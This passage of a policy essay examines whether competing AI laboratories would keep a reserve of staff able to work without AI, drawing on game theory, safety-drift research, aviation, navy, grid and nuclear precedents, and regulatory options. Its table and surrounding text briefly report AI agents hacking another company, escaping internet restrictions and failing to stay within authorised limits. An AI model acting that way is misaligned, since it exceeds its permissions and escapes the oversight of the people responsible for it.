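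The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people chose the unsafe option more often if they were behind or if their opponent had just chosen it. The link with the opponent's choice was stronger. In the fullest statistical model, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8.

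These participants were not running laboratories, and the setbacks hurt only the person who took the risk. Falling behind also had a less consistent effect than the opponent's choice. Still, the results suggest that a laboratory may react to a rival's apparent carelessness even if the danger has not changed. The lead changes every few weeks, so at least one laboratory has usually just fallen behind.

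### How organisations drift towards danger

A laboratory may lose its reserve without anyone deciding to abolish it. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described this kind of process in a 1997 paper on risk management. He pictured an organisation working inside three limits. If it spends too much, it goes out of business. If it asks too much of its staff, they can't do the work. If it cuts too many precautions, it has an accident. Managers demand efficiency to stay away from the financial limit, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs to stay away from the workload limit. Both pressures move the organisation towards the safety limit.

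People usually know when they are over budget or overworked, but they may discover the safety limit only by crossing it. Rasmussen argued that backup precautions make this worse. If one layer of protection fails and the others hold, there is no accident, so staff learn that they can manage without that layer. Meanwhile, someone in another department may be weakening a different layer for equally sensible reasons. One of his examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Separate decisions about the ship's design, loading and timetable had each reduced the margin for error.

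An AI-free reserve is this sort of backup. In an ordinary week, the laboratory's AI tools work, and nothing goes wrong if managers borrow the reserve's members or cancel their practice. Meanwhile, the security team may be relying on the reserve to trace faults by hand, and may have stopped maintaining an older model as a fallback. The laboratory would then have lost both backups, though neither group acted recklessly.

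Rasmussen's account applies even without a race, since any organisation wants to save money and effort. Competition strengthens the pressure and gives everyone a respectable reason to yield to it. His account is much better at explaining accidents afterwards than at predicting them. Many organisations keep up rarely used precautions for decades, so managers can resist the tendency to drift.

### What laboratories have done with other costly promises

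No laboratory has announced an AI-free reserve, so the best evidence is how laboratories have treated other safety measures that take time or computing power.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month, after both its leaders resigned. This is probably the closest precedent for a reserve, because the team's work would have been useful mainly in the future, while product teams wanted the chips immediately. It is discouraging because OpenAI reportedly failed to keep even a public promise, and a reserve might be known only inside the laboratory.

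Testing periods have shrunk too. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of its successor, GPT-4o, into one week in 2024 to meet a launch date, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that some testers had only days to assess new models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites several such press reports, concludes that competing firms mostly intend to deal with catastrophic risks "when we get there", and argues from this for compulsory insurance. Shorter tests are not always worse, since testers can automate more of the work, but employees had complained about the haste.

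Two laboratories have also made their safety rules depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

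Anthropic's new rule closely resembles a result from Armstrong and colleagues. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, so it takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. When leads typically last seven weeks, a laboratory may seldom consider its lead significant. OpenAI's clause is more ambiguous. It could be an excuse to take fewer precautions, but a laboratory that says it will match its rivals' carelessness also gives them a reason to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh find that the threat of a future race can lead firms to hold back now. The threat works only if rivals can see what the laboratory is doing, and they could see a released model more easily than a reserve.

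There is also good evidence that a laboratory will sometimes choose caution despite competition. Besides its two pauses of 2026, described earlier, OpenAI moved engineers to security work. According to the Wall Street Journal, it then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Each of these decisions either took more time than a reserve would in a year or put more revenue at risk.

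### Whether laboratories pay only after something goes wrong

The table compares these cases with Anthropic's six-week postponement and with a case from 2022, when Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude but held it back for months, partly to avoid starting a race.

| Costly measure | Visible problem at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | None | Released in March 2023, after ChatGPT |
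| OpenAI promises 20% of computing power, 2023 | None | Reportedly never delivered |
| OpenAI tests models for months, 2023 | None | Reportedly cut to days for some testers |
| Anthropic promises to pause without safeguards | None | Removed in February 2026 |
| OpenAI halts some training, summer 2026 | Its agents hacked Hugging Face | Kept up for two weeks |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 2026 | An agent got past internet restrictions | Kept up for 11 days |
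| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Poor results in internal tests | October release cancelled |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November 2026 | Known gaps in security and alignment | At least six weeks |

Laboratories mostly made sacrifices after they had seen something go wrong, and most of the measures they took without a visible problem later weakened. Anthropic's caution in 2022 is an exception, though it ended once a rival released its own chatbot. Eight cases are too few to prove much. The measures that followed a problem were also temporary, while most of the others were standing commitments, so laboratories may find it easier to accept any sacrifice that has an end date.

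The pauses also fit the two-laboratory game better than they first appear to. After its agents had hacked another company, OpenAI could expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers if it carried on as before. In the game's terms, the incident raised H, the harm the laboratory itself expected to suffer, above the combined value of the time saved and the chance of leading. A rival also had little to gain from ignoring the same danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several competing laboratories soon supported Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

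A reserve could benefit from the same change of mood, but the mood may not last. Suppose an incident raises a laboratory's estimate of H from $120 million to $200 million, and the laboratory sets up a reserve. The estimate then falls by 10% a year while nothing goes wrong, even though the actual danger may not have changed. After about two and a half years, the estimate drops below $155 million and the laboratory cuts the reserve. The reserve has then lasted half as long as the average wait for a withdrawal in the earlier example.

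A laboratory that wants to keep a reserve would do best to set it up soon after an incident, when managers are willing to fund it, and to give it work with visible results. A crew that reviews critical code will sometimes find a fault that the AI tools missed. If ordinary teams can't restart a training run by hand during a drill, managers would see the same weakness that a real withdrawal of the tools would reveal, without the harm. But drills take time from research, so a laboratory could postpone them for the same reasons it might postpone practice, unless an outside rule requires them.

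## What has kept rarely used skills funded in other fields

Airlines, navies, nuclear-weapons laboratories and power grid operators also spend money on abilities they rarely need. Some have paid for decades, while others stopped once a new technology seemed reliable enough. Their experience suggests what might keep an AI-free reserve funded.

### Flying by hand

Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimate that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time. In January 2013 the FAA advised airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand, but the advice was not binding. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), a report by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had not checked whether pilots flew by hand more as a result.

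The inspector general's staff visited nine airlines. Two discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which seemed to match the FAA's advice, but its senior managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Even graded checks were a weak test of hand flying. A pilot who conducted them for the FAA said most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded.

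The FAA does require practice for some emergencies. In February 2009 a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. A stall warning surprised the captain, who pulled back on the control column when he should have pushed it forward. Congress then ordered the FAA to make airlines train pilots for stalls and for upsets, in which an aircraft tilts or pitches far outside its normal range. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) requires pilots to practise recovering from both in a simulator, and to practise flying by hand at low speed and without a reliable airspeed reading. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

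The FAA expected the rule to cost $274.1 million to $353.7 million and bring $689.2 million in benefits, according to World Airline News. These estimates cover ten years, so the cost is about $27 million to $35 million a year for the whole US airline industry. That is less than half the pay of 50 extra researchers at one AI laboratory. The FAA (2013) estimated that the training would add only 30 to 45 minutes of simulator time to a pilot's recurrent training.

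The benefits are less certain than the costs. The FAA estimated them from 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the training might have prevented or made less severe. Airlines objected that flying had become much safer since 1988 and that the FAA had underestimated the time needed. The FAA replied that serious accidents still happened, and found that using only the last ten years of accidents would raise the estimated benefits by about 17%. If the benefits were half the FAA's estimate, the rule would roughly break even at the higher cost.

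### Finding a position from the stars

Navies once taught all their officers to find a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant. The US Navy largely gave this up when satellite navigation arrived. The Naval Academy cut its full course in the late 1990s, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. *Charting a New Course*, a Navy press article (Arneson, 2015), reports that the main university programme for training officers dropped the subject in 2000 and that the Academy removed it entirely in 2006.

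The Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation to ships' navigators in 2011 and to Naval Academy students in 2015, partly because it feared cyberattacks on electronic navigation. By 2015, about ten years' worth of new lieutenants had missed the instruction, according to TheBlaze's *There Was a Stir When the Naval Academy Stopped Teaching This Old-School Concept* (2015). Timothy Tisch, an instructor at the US Merchant Marine Academy, offered his own materials to help the Naval Academy restart, according to ExecutiveGov. The Merchant Marine Academy had kept the subject. It had less freedom to drop it because an international convention requires merchant deck officers to be able to fix a position from the sun and stars.

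The revived course has only three hours of classroom teaching, with homework and tests. Nearly 600 students a year also see the method used on summer voyages. The head of the Navy ordered the change, and the skill is now a written requirement for new officers. Arneson expects this to make the teaching last. It may, but the Navy wrote the requirement and could remove it again.

### A radio backup that nobody owned

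Loran-C was a network of radio stations that ships and aircraft used to find their position. It was a system rather than a skill, but the government similarly had to decide whether to keep paying for it after satellites had made it nearly redundant.

The US Coast Guard ran 24 Loran-C stations and had spent $160 million over ten years partly modernising the network, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*. The Coast Guard began switching the stations off in February 2010. Ocean Navigator reported an expected saving of $190 million over five years.

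Congress had allowed the closure only if the Coast Guard certified that ships would remain safe and the Department of Homeland Security certified that the country did not need Loran-C as a backup for GPS. Both did so. In *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), the Coast Guard said that Loran-C had never been meant as a full backup and that transport users had adequate alternatives. But the department closed Loran-C while it was still studying whether other critical infrastructure needed a national backup for precise time signals.

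The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) called Loran "an orphan" and disputed the claimed savings, which left out the cost of demolishing and cleaning up the stations. The Coast Guard may well have been right about ships, but it was paying for a signal that might have been most useful to people outside its responsibility, such as telephone network operators. In 2018 Congress ordered the government to build a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if money was available, but the deadline passed without one.

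### Designing weapons that nobody has ordered

The United States last carried out a nuclear test explosion in 1992, and for decades afterwards its weapons laboratories mostly maintained and modified existing designs. Congress feared that their staff would forget how to design new ones. In 2015 it created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, which pays staff to practise the whole process, from early concept to building and testing prototype parts, even when the military has not ordered a weapon.

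Congress gave the programme about $40 million in fiscal 2019 and $70 million in 2020, the latter about 0.6% of that year's roughly $12.5 billion budget for nuclear-weapons work. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* also requires officials to update every year a plan that covers responsiveness and staffing, so it would be difficult to drop the subject quietly.

Warhead designers now have much more real work. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes seven warhead programmes running at once. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports that the W80-4 warhead programme would receive $1 billion in fiscal 2027. That is about 14 times what Congress gave the practice programme in 2020.

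Some manufacturing skills did lapse. The department is now restarting equipment to make a uranium alloy for weapon parts and replacing other processes, some of which it had not used for over 30 years. A practice programme might not have been cheaper, since the country could have paid for decades to preserve methods it now considers too dangerous or inefficient.

### Paying power stations to wait

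Power grids need more plants on the coldest and hottest days than on ordinary ones. Many grid operators therefore pay owners to keep plants available. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., buys this capacity by auction. The capacity for the year from June 2026 cost about $16 billion, which customers pay through their electricity bills.

In January 2014, 22% of PJM's generating capacity was unavailable during extreme cold, although many of the owners were being paid to be ready. PJM then introduced much larger penalties for plants that fail in an emergency. When a severe winter storm hit in December 2022, nearly a quarter of capacity still failed, most of it gas-fired. PJM avoided blackouts and charged the owners about $1.8 billion, which it later reduced by about a third in a settlement.

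The penalties may have prevented worse failures, but they could not make a standby plant reliable. Cold weather also disabled many plants at once, so it was a mistake to count them as independent backups. PJM tests more strictly for one rare emergency, a total blackout. It pays certain plants to be able to start without power from the grid so that they can help restore it, and these plants have to demonstrate this ability every year.

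### What the survivors have in common

| Case | Who pays | Who requires it | How it is tested | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall and upset training | Airlines | The FAA, on Congress's orders | In a simulator, with an instructor | Compulsory since 2019 |
| Everyday hand-flying | Airlines | Nobody; the FAA only advises it | Seldom | Two of nine airlines discouraged it |
| Celestial navigation | US Navy | The Navy's own leaders | Homework and class tests | Gone by 2006, partly back from 2011 |
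| Loran-C | US Coast Guard | Nobody, after the two certifications | Routine use of the signal | Closed in 2010 |
| Nuclear design practice | Taxpayers, through a separate programme | Congress | Exercises with prototypes | Funded for years; lapsed manufacturing skills needed rebuilding |
| Standby power | Electricity customers | Grid operator and federal regulator | Tests and real emergencies | Still funded, but nearly a quarter of capacity failed in 2022 |

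Loran-C and the nuclear programme each cost roughly $40 million to $70 million a year, and only Loran-C closed, so price does not explain which of these survived. The nuclear programme seems to have lasted because somebody with power over the budget continued to insist on it. Airlines likewise provide the training that the FAA requires and are less reliable about the hand-flying it only recommends.

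Training in the compulsory skills also takes very little time. Pilots get less than an hour in the simulator, and naval students get three hours in class. None of these cases is a precedent for making an employer give up 5% of its skilled staff's time. Capacity payments are large, but plant owners receive them rather than pay them.

An outside requirement keeps an ability funded, but it doesn't show that the ability still exists. PJM learned in 2014 that it had been paying for plants that could not run. The nuclear weapons programme has no equivalent test, because nobody can explode a new design to find out whether it works.

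Some technology companies started practising for failures without a regulator making them. Netflix has for years used a program called Chaos Monkey to switch off its own servers at random during working hours, so that its engineers build services that can survive a failure. Google disrupts its own systems in regular disaster exercises. These companies have a strong reason to practise, because servers fail often and they lose customers immediately when there is an outage. A laboratory that expects to lose its AI tools once every five years has a much weaker reason, so it probably needs someone outside to insist on it.

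### A requirement on every laboratory

A law could require each frontier laboratory to employ people who can do certain tasks without AI. Laboratories would pay, and might pass some of the cost on to customers. In the earlier two-laboratory game, each gained $35 million a year by cutting its reserve. A fine would remove that gain if the fine times the yearly chance of being caught exceeded $35 million. For example, the fine would have to exceed $175 million if the chance were 20%, but only $39 million if inspections raised it to 90%.

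The FAA's rule lists manoeuvres that pilots must practise, and a rule for laboratories should also list tasks. An inspector could ask staff to restart a training run or find a planted fault in the access controls, on computers that cannot reach any AI model. If the rule counted hours of practice instead, a laboratory could record meetings as unassisted work, and staff could consult a model on their phones. If the list never changed, a laboratory could drill three people in exactly those tasks, so the inspector would have to vary them.

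A rival not bound by the rule, perhaps in another country, would gain up to nine days a year on a laboratory with a 50-person reserve, but less than two days on one with a crew of ten. Legislators who worry about foreign competition therefore have a good reason to ask for a small crew and test it properly.

### Paying laboratories to be ready

Governments could instead pay laboratories to keep a tested standby crew, much as grid operators pay for capacity. The money would come from taxpayers or an industry levy. In the earlier pay example, moving ten existing researchers to unassisted work cost the laboratory $20 million a year in lost output. Paying the laboratory that amount would cover the loss but would not make up the lost time, so a rival that didn't join the scheme could still get a day or two ahead each year. The offer of payment would, however, give the rival more reason to join.

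The main risk is that the government would pay for nothing. A laboratory could put forward people who already like working without AI and would have been kept anyway. Two laboratories could name the same contractors, who could not work for both if AI were withdrawn across the industry. The government should pay only after a crew passes a test, and if the crew fails in a real withdrawal, the laboratory should lose more than it has been paid. Experience with the grid suggests that some crews would fail even under these terms.

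Such payments would also be hard to defend politically. Anthropic earns $20 million in under three hours, and voters might reasonably ask why they should pay for its precautions.

### A shared reserve at public institutes

Fifty people at universities or public institutes would cost about $15 million a year on the earlier estimate. If the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 split this equally, each would pay $2.5 million a year. The companies would keep nearly all their own researchers on AI-assisted work, so one that refused to join would gain almost no time over the others. It could still benefit from a safer industry without contributing, but that would be a smaller problem than a race between companies.

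This makes a shared reserve the easiest of these schemes to sustain under competition, though it might be the least useful in a crisis, because outsiders would know each laboratory's code less well. If an official order stopped AI tools at all six companies, 50 people would mean only about eight per company. They might do more good by teaching, as Tisch did when he offered his course to the Naval Academy.

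The companies could weaken the scheme by giving the outsiders an old copy of the code or a tidy test system. An institute under pressure to publish could also let its staff use AI. A fair check would be to send some of the staff to a laboratory at short notice and ask them to repair a fault in a copy of its current system. Laboratories might also hire away the institute's best people, so it would need money to replace them.

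### Unannounced drills

The Office of Inspector General's report describes a 2013 NASA study in which airline pilots faced some emergencies in the predictable way they knew from training and others that came as more of a surprise. The study found that what pilots had learned in training might not carry over well to real flights. Similarly, a drill that a laboratory announces a month ahead would show how its staff perform after a month's preparation rather than without warning.

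Drills also reduce output very little. If 100 researchers lost their AI tools without warning for one day, twice a year, the laboratory would lose about three researcher-years of output at an uplift of 5, compared with 200 for the 50-person reserve. For a laboratory with 2,000 researchers, the delay would be about three hours a year, so rivals not bound by the rule would gain almost nothing. These figures are illustrative and leave out the time needed to prepare the tasks.

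An outside examiner should choose the date, people and tasks for each drill, and record how long each repair takes and whether it works. Otherwise, managers could warn their teams or put their best engineers on duty. They could also claim that every proposed date was too close to a release, so the rule should limit how often they can postpone. Safety monitoring would have to continue throughout the drill, because turning off the AI monitors while AI agents were still running could cause the kind of accident the drill was meant to prepare for.

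A drill shows whether people can work without AI, but two days a year are too few to keep them in practice. If staff repeatedly failed the drill, the laboratory would have evidence that it needs a standing crew.

AI-free work can also measure uplift if the examiner chooses by lot who does it. One day is enough for repairs, but research would take weeks. A laboratory that wants this information anyway could get it by rotating the reserve's members by lot, and would not need a separate trial. Avoiding the two-week trial described earlier would save output equal to about 8% of what the laboratory forgoes by keeping the reserve.

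The information could be worth more than that. Estimates of Anthropic's uplift from AI differ widely, and one of the company's safety thresholds depends on how much AI speeds up its research, so it has good reason to find out. A reserve of volunteers would be much less helpful, because people who enjoy working without AI are probably better at it than other researchers.

### What current rules require

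None of the main laws and agreements on frontier AI appears to require a laboratory to keep anyone able to do research or repairs without AI. They mostly require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models agree to assess risks such as loss of control, and to give the people who manage those risks enough staff, money and computing power. The code does not address whether those people could work without their AI tools. The Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but this does not require developers to maintain researchers' ability to work without AI.

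New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers safety plans and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a little more relevant because it requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A reserve of researchers who can work without AI would be a sensible way to manage part of that risk, but the law does not require one. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but not to be able to continue their work afterwards.

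It is less certain whether Illinois's SB 315 requires unaided skill. It also concerns frontier AI, and the other state laws have no such requirement, so it probably doesn't either, but anyone relying on this should check the bill's text.

The voluntary White House accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Press accounts of it do not mention staff who work without AI. The laboratories' safety frameworks mainly set tests and safeguards for models. As described earlier, OpenAI expects that staff can judge an alert within 30 minutes. That assumes some human skill, but OpenAI has not announced any test of whether staff could do it without AI.

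A laboratory could use California's SB 53 to make its promise harder to break. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a laboratory included a tested reserve in its framework and then neglected it, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the laboratory could change the framework if it published its reasons within 30 days. The $1 million is also small compared with the $35 million that cutting the reserve was worth in the two-laboratory game.

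The EU could impose a much larger penalty. It can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its late-2026 revenue rate. That would be more than enough to make a reserve worth keeping, but the EU would first have to make keeping one a legal duty.
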